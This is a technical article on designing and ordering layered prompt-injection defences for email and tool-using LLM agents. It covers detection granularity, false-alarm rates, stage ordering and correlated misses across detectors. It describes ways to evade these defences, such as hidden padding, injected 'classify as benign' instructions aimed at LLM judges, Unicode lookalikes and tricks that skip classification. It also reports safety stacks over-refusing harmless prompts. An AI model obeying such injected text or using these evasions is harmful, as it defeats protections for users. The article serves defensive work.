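If one sentence in a 40-sentence email is an injection, a classifier that scores the whole email may give it a low score because nearly all of the text is harmless. The hostile sentence stands out more when it is scored separately. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense for MCP Tools*, Lebedel gives this reason for the design of a detector from StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software. The detector scores every sentence and flags the message if any score exceeds the threshold.

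The price is more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless sentence had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance for a harmless email of 40 sentences would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If a detector scores each sentence of a 40-sentence email separately, its false-positive rate per sentence would have to be about 0.025% to keep the rate for the whole email at 1%. Sentences in one email resemble each other, so scoring them separately probably raises the whole-email rate by less than this calculation implies, but a threshold chosen for whole emails will still be too low for single sentences. Sentence scoring also loses context. An attacker can spread a request over several sentences like "Send it to the address below", which is harmless in most emails.

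Chunks of a few hundred tokens are a compromise, and they should overlap because an injection that crosses a boundary may look harmless in both halves. Rennervate, a method from Zhong and colleagues, scores individual tokens instead and reports an attack only if it finds a long enough unbroken run of suspicious ones, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

Many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, and developers often cut longer texts to fit. indepth.dev's code keeps the first 512 *characters*, roughly the first 90 words. An injection in the third paragraph of an email would then pass unscored. A chain that can't scan a whole message should cut the agent's copy at the same point as the detector's.

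### Text aimed at the detector

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. A fake cloud-storage renewal notice contained the fine print of an Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. A fake health-insurance announcement contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless text would lead an automatic detector to classify the emails as harmless.

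Sublime's system caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a case where it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct examples in the week of the interview. The report is therefore good evidence that attackers are trying the method, but it doesn't provide any evidence that they succeed.

Bertiger and Wescott call the hidden padding indirect prompt injection, but it contains no instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions has nothing to find. The padding is most dangerous when a detector gives the whole original message one score. A sanitizer that keeps only visible text removes the padding. The chain can then score the visible and hidden text separately and act on the higher score.

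Other senders address the judge directly. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text instructing any "LLM" to classify the message as "benign". In a follow-up to the May report, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) write that attempts to obtain a harmless verdict account for almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in the wild. Sublime protects mailboxes, so its sample favors attacks on email filters, but a judge in front of a mail agent is still likely to be a target.

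An attacker can lower a classifier's score but can't give it instructions, so it is exposed in fewer ways than a judge. The developer can limit the damage from a manipulated judge by giving it no tools, wrapping the message in markers, and accepting only a number or one of a few fixed words as its answer. The code should treat any other answer as a failure and follow the stage's rule for failures. If the judge also writes an explanation, that text shouldn't go to the agent, because it may repeat the attack. Even with these measures, the judge can still return a wrong verdict in the accepted format.

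Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for AlignmentCheck. They reduce it by showing the judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, not tool results. An inbound judge can't use that protection because it has to read the untrusted message.

### How many alarms are real?

A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages would be better than most of the results above, but most of its alarms would still be false in an inbox where attacks are rare. If an office inbox receives 10,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks, the detector catches 9.5 attacks on average and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Only about 9% of its roughly 109 alarms are real.

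The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of messages that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every attack would raise the result only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

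Now suppose that the same detector screens a public support inbox where 500 of 10,000 messages are attacks:

| | Office inbox | Support inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 500 |
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 475 |
| False alarms | 100 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 83% |
| Attacks missed | 0.5 | 25 |

An alarm from the support inbox is much more trustworthy than one from the office, so automatic blocking is easier to justify there. But more attacks also reach the agent through the support inbox: 25 in every 20,000 messages, compared with one at the office.

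A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. In the office inbox, blocking stops 9.5 attacks but also 100 harmless messages, so it is worthwhile if letting an attack through does, on average, more than about 10.5 times as much harm as losing a harmless message. That is likely for an agent that can send invoices to strangers, but doubtful for one that only writes summaries. In the support inbox, the harm ratio only has to exceed 0.2.

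Quarantine only delays harmless messages, so its main drawback is the time someone spends reviewing them. At a minute each, 109 alarms take almost two hours to review. A reviewer who finds ten false alarms for every real one may also start releasing messages out of habit, including malicious ones.

Published false positive rates are often far above 1%. Lebedel reports a rate of 16.5% for StackOne's own detector, measured on three public datasets totaling about 89,000 texts. At that rate, the office inbox would produce about 1,650 false alarms. Lebedel still describes this rate as low in the summary table.

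### Harmless text that looks like an attack

False alarms are also unevenly distributed. A detector that has learned to associate "ignore" with attacks will repeatedly flag some correspondents and never flag others. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject dataset to measure this. They identified 113 words typical of attacks by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the results by hand.

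They tested several detectors on these sentences, on ordinary harmless text and on attacks:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
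| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, hardly ever flagged the harmless sentences in NotInject but missed most attacks. Each could score very well on a test that measured only one kind of error.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. In their tests, this reduced the share of NotInject sentences it flagged from 36% to 13% and slightly increased the share of attacks it caught.

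Newer general safety models flag fewer NotInject sentences, but some still flag more as the number of suspicious words rises. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of sentences with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0% and 2.7%. Defences built for prompt injection also have this problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one trigger word into a harmless request raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words did not.

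Training a detector on harmless examples similar to those in a benchmark can make it look better than it is. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) reduced false positives on NotInject from 65.2% to 0.6% by adding other NotInject sentences to the training data. Shire and Kim's results suggest that such a gain may not extend to real messages. They tested on 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks and 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Extra training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false positives on the first group but left many on the second.

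Before that extra training, one of their detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but still flagged about a third of the public security-related prompts. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, up to a maximum of 1.) They tried every threshold for three types of classifier, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts. A company whose staff discuss security by email can therefore expect many more false alarms than a furniture supplier, whatever the threshold.

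### Tuning on live traffic

Benchmarks predict little about how a detector will perform on a particular inbox, so developers should first run it in monitor-only mode, where it scores every message and logs its verdict but blocks none. The detector doesn't protect the agent during this time, so the other stages should stay on and risky tools should require approval.

A developer can then use the log to set a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless messages, so that about 1% of them exceed it. A developer can do the same with a few thousand real messages after removing any attacks, but the result describes only past messages. *SearchInject* (2026) chose a threshold that kept false positives below 0.5% on its calibration data and caught 80% of hostile pages there, but it warns that the 0.5% limit may not hold for new samples.

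Monitoring measures false positives well because somebody can read everything the detector flagged, but it reveals little about misses. In the office inbox, the detector leaves about 9,890 messages unflagged, which contain an average of 0.5 attacks. Somebody who read 500 of those messages at random would have about a one in forty chance of finding an attack. The developer therefore has to estimate the miss rate by sending test attacks through the chain, preferably several kinds written in the style of the company's usual mail.

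Those tests need repeating as attackers change their methods. Hashmi and colleagues used data from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant perform unauthorised actions. They trained a classifier to predict which emails would get past the assistant's defences. Its F1 score was 0.82 when they split the emails randomly into training and test sets, but 0.46 when they trained it on emails from the contest's first phase and tested it on emails from the second. The random split, which is the usual way to test a classifier, overstated how well this one would work on later emails.

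Monitor-only mode is also useful after a detector goes into service, to test each new rule or retrained model beside the current one. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on new attacks raised its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%. An average over all sources would have hidden most of that increase, so the log should let the developer count false positives separately for each channel and regular sender.

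## Why does the order of the stages matter?

Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. The stages of a chain often don't. A detector that runs before the sanitizer tests a different text from one that runs after it, even if the detector's code is the same. A toy rule that blocks the harmless phrase "blue door" shows the difference:

```python
def detect(text):
    return "block" if "blue door" in text else "pass"

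def clean(text):
    return text.replace("\u200b", "")    # removes zero-width spaces

message = "the blue\u200b door"
detect(message)           # pass
detect(clean(message))    # block
```

If the detector runs first, it passes the message. The sanitizer then removes the zero-width space, and the agent reads "the blue door". Neither stage has a bug, but together they deliver the phrase that the detector was supposed to stop.

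Deleting text can cause the same trouble without any invisible characters. Suppose a sanitizer deletes the phrase instead of blocking the message:

```python
"blueblue door door".replace("blue door", "")    # "blue door"
```

The text "blueblue door door" contains the phrase "blue door" once, in the middle. Deleting it joins the "blue" on its left to the " door" on its right, which forms the phrase again. A second deletion would remove it, so a stage that deletes text should repeat until nothing changes. The loop always ends because each deletion shortens the text, but a sender could nest the phrase thousands of times to slow it down. It therefore makes sense to block a message that is still changing after a few rounds.

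### An old weakness in ordinary software

Programmers knew about this mistake long before LLM agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that validate input before converting it to canonical form. In its example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program ends up outside the safe folder. The fix is to resolve the path before checking it.

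The broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-179*, covers any check that runs before a stage that modifies the input. In one of its examples, the code checks for two consecutive dots and then deletes tildes, so `.~.` passes the check and becomes `..`. MITRE's *CWE-182* covers filters that collapse harmless-looking data into a dangerous value, such as a web filter that removed a script tag nested inside another one. Code that seems to do everything required can still do it in the wrong order. In an example from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a program normalises a suspicious string only when it writes the log entry, after the check has missed it.

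SEI, a software engineering institute that publishes secure coding rules, forbids any change to a string after validation. It also recommends replacing unwanted characters with U+FFFD, a symbol that Unicode reserves for unreadable characters, instead of deleting them, so that the text on either side doesn't join up. SEI took this advice from a Unicode report that the Unicode Consortium stopped maintaining in 2014, but the reasoning about joined strings still holds. In a middleware chain, replacement suits unwanted phrases better than invisible characters, because putting a visible symbol in place of an invisible character inside "Payment" would make a legitimate invoice harder to read. CommandSans, the tagger that deletes instructions to an AI, could leave "[removed]" wherever it deletes text.

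Unlike a file path, text sent to an LLM has no single canonical form. A file system resolves a path in one fixed way, so a program can compute the canonical form and check exactly what the system will use. Canonicalising a message first removes simple disguises, but an LLM can still interpret misspellings, other languages and many encodings that no sanitizer has reduced to plain text.

### The last detector reads what the agent reads

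The last detector must read the same text that the agent will read. If a later stage changes that text, the chain has to check it again, unless the change can't create an attack. For a pattern rule, a developer can sometimes prove that a change is safe by showing that any text that passes the rule will still pass after the change. Nobody can prove this for a trained classifier or a judge, because any edit may shift the score. Developers should therefore make few changes after the last detector, and know exactly what each one can do to a message.

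DOMPurify's developers give a similar warning that anyone who modifies the HTML after their sanitizer has run may undo the sanitising. *CodeSentinel* (2026), a defence for coding agents, departs from the rule. Its three detection layers all score the original code, and it cleans the flagged parts once at the end, because repeated edits during detection would make the scores unstable. The agent therefore reads cleaned text that no layer has scored. Running the cheapest layer again on the final text would close most of that gap at little cost.

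Following the rule doesn't guarantee detection. The sanitizer in the agent program Zeph searches for 17 injection patterns, which match only ASCII letters. If someone writes a phrase with Cyrillic lookalikes, the sanitizer misses it, but the model receives the same text and may well understand it. The developers list this as a known gap.

More aggressive normalisation can also make a detector worse. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, a different task from finding injections, against lookalike letters and zero-width characters. Cleaning the text with NFKC and a short table of lookalikes returned every detector to its normal performance at the same threshold. The full Unicode list of lookalikes reversed more of the substitutions (98.0% against 61.8%) but didn't restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors flag human writing as AI-written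 more often. In one collection, it changed 15% of the clean documents, compared with 3% for the short table. A detector's threshold is valid only for text cleaned the same way as the text used to set it, so the detector needs recalibrating after any change to the sanitizer.

The rule still allows an earlier detector to read the original message. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw bytes and the canonical text, and raising an alert when normalisation has removed control or formatting characters. It also recommends that the detector and the agent tokenize Unicode in the same way. Otherwise they can turn the same characters into different tokens.

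In OpenClaw, the rule favours a late hook. Zhao and colleagues put their defence's prompt screen at `before_prompt_build`, which they describe as the last boundary before the model reasons. But other plugins can add context at the same hook, and a lower-priority handler could do so after the screen has run. `before_agent_run` comes later, when the prompt is complete.

#### Cutting long messages

Truncating a message before detection is safe because the detector and the agent then work from the same text. Zeph does this before applying its patterns. A limit inside the detector is risky because the message itself may stay at full length. The *content-guard* plug-in from it-huset, which screens messages between OpenClaw agents, classifies at most the first 50,000 characters. Its documentation doesn't mention shortening the message itself, so the receiving agent may get the rest unchecked, as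 with indepth.dev's 512-character cut.

Noqta's *AI Agent Guardrails in TypeScript* (2026) uses a third arrangement. Its rules search the entire text, and the code then cuts the agent's copy to 8,000 characters. The rules therefore check everything the agent reads, but the program also spends time on text the agent never reads and may block a message because of it. The cut can also change the meaning of what remains. A security newsletter might contain the sentence "Send the deposit to the new account today", followed by an explanation that this is a typical fraud. A judge that read both sentences would pass the newsletter, but if the cut falls between them, the agent receives the request without the explanation. This hardly matters for pattern rules, which ignore the explanation anyway, but a judge should run after the cut.

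#### Translation and summaries

Some detectors work best in English, so a developer may want to translate a message before scoring it. If the agent then reads the original, the detector has approved a different text. The translating model might soften a command, leave out a line or follow an instruction in the message. The chain can give the agent the translation the detector read, or score both versions and act on the higher score. The first option loses nuances that may matter to the user, and the second relies partly on a score in a language the detector handles less well.

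Summaries need to be checked after they are written. it-huset designed the content-guard plug-in for a setup in which a search agent reads web pages and sends its findings to the main agent. The plug-in checks that message but not the pages because, according to it-huset, the message contains whatever actually reaches the main agent, however the search agent put it together. Zeph has an optional version of the same idea, in which one model summarises untrusted content and a second checks the summary for injections.

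That protects the reader of the summary, but the model that writes it still processes the raw page, so it should have only the tools it needs to search and read. Running a detector on the page before the model summarises it would also help, since hidden text is rarely recognisable in the summary.

#### Decoding

A detector that runs before decoding searches the wrong characters. MITRE records a program that looked for angle brackets in web addresses before it converted the percent codes that can stand for them. MITRE recommends decoding first and never decoding the same input twice, because the second pass can turn text that has already passed the check into something dangerous.

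*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on agents that make payments, seems to recommend the opposite. Its input scanner caught full-width letters and HTML entities but missed instructions in Base64 and percent-encoding. For messages with several layers of encoding, the paper proposes decoding until nothing changes and scanning at every level, though it didn't test this. The proposal is compatible with MITRE's advice if only the detector's copy goes through the extra rounds of decoding. Those rounds need a limit, since a small compressed file can expand to an enormous one.

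#### Delimiters

Zeph processes outside content in a fixed order. It truncates the text, strips control characters, searches for injection patterns, escapes any copies of its own wrapper tags, and wraps the result in those tags with a note that the content is data. The search's position matters because its patterns include the wrapper's closing tags. A search run after escaping would miss forged closing tags, and one run after wrapping would match the genuine tag in every message.

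Adding the wrapper after the last check is safe because the developer writes all of its text except the tool name or page address, which Zeph inserts into the opening tag. An outsider can choose a page's address, so Zeph escapes those values too.

Some sanitizers neutralise a forged delimiter by inserting a zero-width character into it. This works only if no later stage strips zero-width characters, so a developer who adds such a stage as an extra precaution would restore the forged delimiter.

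### A partial order

A partial order fixes the sequence of some pairs and leaves the rest open. The rule about the last detector accounts for several of the required pairs, and the others come from authentication, cost and privacy:

| Earlier | Later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Signature check | The signature covers the whole body, so the check has to read all of it |
| Signature check | Parser | Forged requests never reach the parser |
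| Signature check | Duplicate check and limit per sender | Forged requests can't use up a real sender's quota or identifiers |
| Decoding and cleaning | Text detectors | A disguise would hide the attack |
| Cleaning | Redaction | An invisible character can split an account number |
| Redaction | Outside detector | The text leaves the company |
| Length limit, translation, summary | Last detector | The agent reads the result |
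| Last detector | Escaping, then wrapper | The wrapper could trigger the detector |

Verifying a webhook's signature before parsing its body protects the parser, which a malformed or deeply nested body may crash or keep busy. If the signature check comes first, only someone with the key can send the parser anything. The program must then parse the same bytes it verified. Two JSON parsers can disagree about a body that contains the same field twice, so verifying a re-encoded copy might approve one value while the agent receives the other. Similarly, an email's DKIM check has to run before any stage edits the body, because the edit will break the signature.

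Rate limits belong in two places. A limit per network address can run before anything else, where it protects the signature check. A limit per customer must come after the chain has verified the customer's identity. Otherwise, an attacker could use up a customer's limit with forged requests, and the chain would reject the real ones.

Redaction appears to break the rule about the last detector, because the outside detector reads text with gaps while the agent may need the full version. The conflict matters for many chains. it-huset's plug-ins send the text to models through an outside service called OpenRouter. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a hardened version of OpenClaw for regulated organisations, excludes hosted injection scanners because they send content outside. Where the rules permit an outside detector, how much it can miss depends on the size of the gaps. If the redactor replaces only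 strings that fit a narrow format, such as a card number with a valid check digit, nobody can hide a sentence in a gap. If it removes everything between the markers that usually surround a private key, a sender can put an instruction between the same markers, and the outside detector won't receive it. A detector on the company's own machines should read the unredacted text.

This sequence for a signed webhook from a support desk satisfies all the rows:

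```
size limit -> signature -> duplicates and sender's limit -> parser
  -> provenance label -> decoding and cleaning -> length limit
  -> rules -> local classifier
  -> redaction (judge's copy only) -> outside judge
  -> escaping -> wrapper -> agent
```

A customer might paste a card number from a web page into a ticket, with an invisible character between two of the digits. The signature proves that the support desk sent the ticket, and the label records that an outsider wrote it. Cleaning removes the invisible character. The length limit cuts a long error log at the end and adds a note. The rules and the classifier find nothing, the redactor replaces the card number in the judge's copy, and the judge passes the message. Escaping and wrapping follow, and the agent reads the ticket.

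If a developer moved redaction ahead of cleaning, the redactor wouldn't recognise the split number, and the chain would send it to an outside company. Prompt injection tests wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would receive the same text as before.

Published designs agree on the central part of this order. The *Threat model* in the documentation for Laravel AI Guardrails, a package for a PHP web framework, gives the sequence for prompts as normalising, screening, refusing before the model runs, and recording the attempt. Noqta normalises before it screens and adds its delimiters last, as Zeph does. The designs differ mainly on the length limit.

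Otherwise, the order is flexible. The rules and the local classifier read the same text and can only block, so they give the same final verdict in either order or in parallel. Redaction can run before or after the local classifier because it changes only the judge's copy of the message. The chain can fill in each field of the label as the information becomes available, as long as the label is complete before any stage uses it.

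### What a good order saves

Where the order is free, cost can decide it. If stage A costs *a* and rejects a message with probability *p*, and stage B costs *b* and rejects with probability *q*, independently of A, then running A first costs on average

*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*

because B runs only on messages that A passes. Running B first costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. Subtracting *a* + *b* from both leaves −*pb* and −*qa*, so A should go first whenever

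*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

With more than two stages, swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the stages around them, since the same messages get past the pair in either order. A developer can therefore sort any number of independent stages by running time divided by rejection probability, lowest first. The fastest stage usually comes first, but not always. A 1 ms rule that rejects one message in a thousand has a ratio of 1,000, while a 50 ms classifier that rejects one in five has a ratio of 250. The classifier should go first, although this saves only 0.15 ms per message.

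The savings depend almost entirely on how many messages the chain rejects. Here are two inboxes with a classifier that takes 90 ms and a judge that takes 500 ms:

| | Inbox under heavy attack | Ordinary office inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier rejects | 40% | 1% |
| Judge rejects | 50% | 1% |
| Average time, classifier first | 390 ms | 585 ms |
| Average time, judge first | 545 ms | 589 ms |
| Saved by the better order | 28% | 0.7% |

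In the office inbox, about 98% of messages pass both stages, and every one of them needs both checks whatever the order. No arrangement of these two stages can save more than about 2% of the 590 ms that they take together. Running them at the same time would use almost the same amount of computing and cut the wait to 500 ms, which is a better bargain for an inbox where nearly everything is harmless. (The judge could then start only after redaction, as before.)

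The formula also assumes that the stages reject independently, but detectors often catch the same attacks. If the classifier has already removed most of what the judge would reject, the judge's rejection probability is lower on the remaining messages than on all messages. The developer should measure that probability on the messages that reach the judge.

Stages that never reject anything have no finite ratio, so the formula would put a sanitiser last. The partial order has to take precedence over the formula. Breaking that order would save little time, because cleaning is fast. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-web content, found that Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the time of the whole pipeline and that sanitising content on arrival added 3.1%.

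In *How we approach AI security*, Gowda describes how the company Speakeasy checks agent traffic with exact patterns first, then language-processing tools, then a judge. He points out that the checks that are cheapest to run are also the repeatable ones. Repeatability is another reason, besides cost, to start with rules, because it makes a block easier to explain to the sender.

### Letting a cheap stage clear a message

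Real savings on harmless mail require a stage that can end the checks early by declaring a message safe. In a cascade of this kind, the cheap stage settles the clear cases and forwards only the doubtful ones. If the 90 ms classifier clears 90% of messages and sends the rest to the judge, the average falls to

90 + 0.1 × 500 = 140 ms

compared with 585 ms in the office inbox above.

The drawback of a cascade is that the judge never reads the messages the classifier clears. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the attacks it reads, and the classifier clears 60% of attacks because they resemble ordinary mail. A chain that sends everything to the judge would miss 20% of attacks. The cascade would miss the 60% that the classifier cleared and 20% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 68%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed in Lan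 and colleagues' test had very low scores.

Adding a detector to a chain can raise the miss rate if the detector can clear messages, letting them skip later stages, but not if stages can only block. Descriptions of a cascade don't always specify which kind it is. Gowda writes that only what a lightweight check can't resolve goes on to the next one. A pattern match resolves the question and saves a call to the judge, but a search that doesn't find a banned string shows only that the string is absent. If a developer treats "no match" as "safe", every message the weakest detector doesn't recognise skips the remaining checks.

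Clearance is especially risky when it depends on the text itself. The content-guard plug-in skips classification if a message contains one of several strings typical of the anti-bot pages shown by Cloudflare, a web security company. it-huset reasons that such pages aren't injections and that the agent has to deal with them itself. But an attacker can include one of those strings in a web page to skip classification. The plug-in is otherwise strict, and blocks the message if its model returns an error.

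Clearance is much safer when it rests on facts that an outsider can't write into a message. A validly signed payment notice that contains only numbers and values from a fixed list has no field that could hold an instruction. A page identical to one that the full chain approved an hour ago doesn't need to be judged again if the chain compares a cryptographic hash and nobody has changed the detectors since. For anything else that a fast stage clears, the chain can still send a random sample to the judge. Sampling 1% of the cleared messages adds about 4.5 ms to the average in the example above and gives the developer some idea of what the shortcut lets through.

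The opposite mistake is to put a computationally heavy stage where its result doesn't affect the final decision. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined BARBICAN, a gateway for agents' tool calls that their own research group had built. Of 25,000 test prompts, it sent 7,453 borderline ones to a neural classifier. A safety rule prevented the classifier from clearing a threat alone, and the gateway blocked 1,330 of the 1,342 prompts that the classifier labeled benign. Even if the classifier had labeled every prompt benign, it could have released only 152, all of them attacks. It therefore could not get a harmless prompt released, and replacing it with a much stronger classifier barely changed the results.

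In seven of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, a later stage receives only the messages that an earlier one forwards. The usual way to measure the later stage's effect is to switch it off, but in BARBICAN that changed from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on what the gateway did with the messages the stage would have received. They propose keeping the stage in place and running the chain twice, with the stage's answer fixed to "benign" in one run and "malicious" in the other. If the chain's decisions hardly differ between the two runs, the developer should change the routing before paying for a better model.

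## How much protection does each extra layer add?

An extra detector protects the agent only if it catches attacks that the rest of the chain misses. Suppose that three detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But suppose that 5% of attacks evade all three for the same reason, perhaps because they read like ordinary business mail. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets past all three is now

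0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or 5%, which is 50 times as high. Testing the detectors one at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each detector has the same miss rate in both. A fourth detector with the same weakness would lower the total by only about 0.01 percentage points.

For two detectors that read the same message, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

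joint miss rate = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times *r*. A moderate correlation of 0.4 raises that share from 1% to 4.6%.

False alarms accumulate too, because the chain blocks a message if any detector flags it. Three detectors with independent false positive rates of 1% flag

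1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

of harmless mail. In the office inbox used earlier to work out how many alarms are real, that means about 300 false alarms instead of 100. Overlap helps here, since the rate stays at 1% if all three flag the same harmless messages.

A chain can also use majority voting. If it blocks a message only when at least two of the three detectors flag it, and their errors are independent, it blocks 0.03% of harmless mail and misses 2.8% of attacks, which is better than any single detector on both counts. With the shared weakness, the miss rate is 5.8%. However, at least two detectors have to run on every message, so a lightweight one can't block an obvious attack by itself.

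### Which detectors miss the same attacks?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions proposed by an agent. The test set had 1,119 actions, including 560 dangerous ones that a check should block. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four judges running on GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

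Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have the same effect. For two judges with equal miss rates, this is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(single miss rate) = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

so the second judge added about a third of a layer. Pairs of the patterns and a judge came to between 1.8 and 2.1 layers. The likely reason is that the patterns match characters while the judges all interpret meaning, but some actions may simply be hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

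A detector's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much protection it added. For each set of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the set missed and an additional check caught. Over the four sets, the patterns caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. An expanded list of patterns missed fewer actions when tested alone (11.1% instead of 13.9%) but caught the same 86. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when tested alone but still caught nine that the judges had missed. These counts treat a referral to a human as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the patterns' lead narrows to 31 catches against 21 for a fourth judge.

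The result supports combining different kinds of detector, but it probably overstates how well the patterns work, because their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases. On a separate collection, the patterns missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and the pairs of patterns and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Also, nobody was trying to evade the checks, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

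Layers overlap most when they all use the same detector. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate for multi-agent systems that compares each sentence with a list of known attack phrases. The same gate runs at six points. It greatly reduced direct prompt injection, which had succeeded 80% of the time on one of the models, but had little effect on reworded attacks. Extra positions are useful when content enters the system at several points, but a message that gets past the first gate will also get past the other five, because they all run the same check.

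Even good measurements of individual layers don't predict how the whole chain will perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven jailbreak safeguards on a small open model. Against one attack method, a guard classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. With a second method, 19% of attacks got past the classifier. The researchers' estimate for the full stack, which combined their measurements of individual safeguards, was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the stack refused 83%. Jailbreaks of an older model are weak evidence about injection rates in a current mail agent, but the discrepancy is a good reason to test the assembled chain.

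A result for one order of the stages may not hold for another, but hardly any experiments have run the same stages in different orders against the same attacks. The reasons given earlier for ordering the stages come from logic and old software faults, not from such experiments.

### A contest against stacked email defences

*LLMail-Inject*, a public contest to attack an email assistant, provides the most relevant evidence for inbound chains. Participants wrote an email, and a simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences didn't flag it, and the assistant sent the required text to the required address. Participants knew which defences were in place, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and could fail without penalty. In the main phase, from December 2024 to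 February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

The defences were spotlighting, a Microsoft classifier called Prompt Shield, an LLM judge, and TaskTracker, which examines how the model's internal activations change when it reads the email. Some levels combined all of them. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini in the scenario where the attacker had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email:

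| Defence | Share of teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All combined | 17% |

Adding the other defences to the judge roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded, even though teams could see the result of every attempt. One team in six still got through the combined defences. Each percentage counts only the teams that tried that level, so if mainly the stronger teams attempted the combined defences, stacking adds more protection than the table shows.

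For the second phase, the organisers replaced the classifier, rewrote the judge's prompt, added defensive instructions, removed special tokens from the emails and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. No team then got past the full combination of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made all these changes together, the result doesn't show which ones helped.

The organisers also reran the detectors on 25,323 emails from the main phase that had made the assistant call its sending tool. Prompt Shield missed 39.6% of them, and two versions of TaskTracker missed 23.9% and 11.9%. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed 1.1% of the emails, but they missed 4.4%. The judge alone missed 0.6%. Adding the other three detectors reduced this to 0.2%, so they caught about 100 attacks that the judge had missed.

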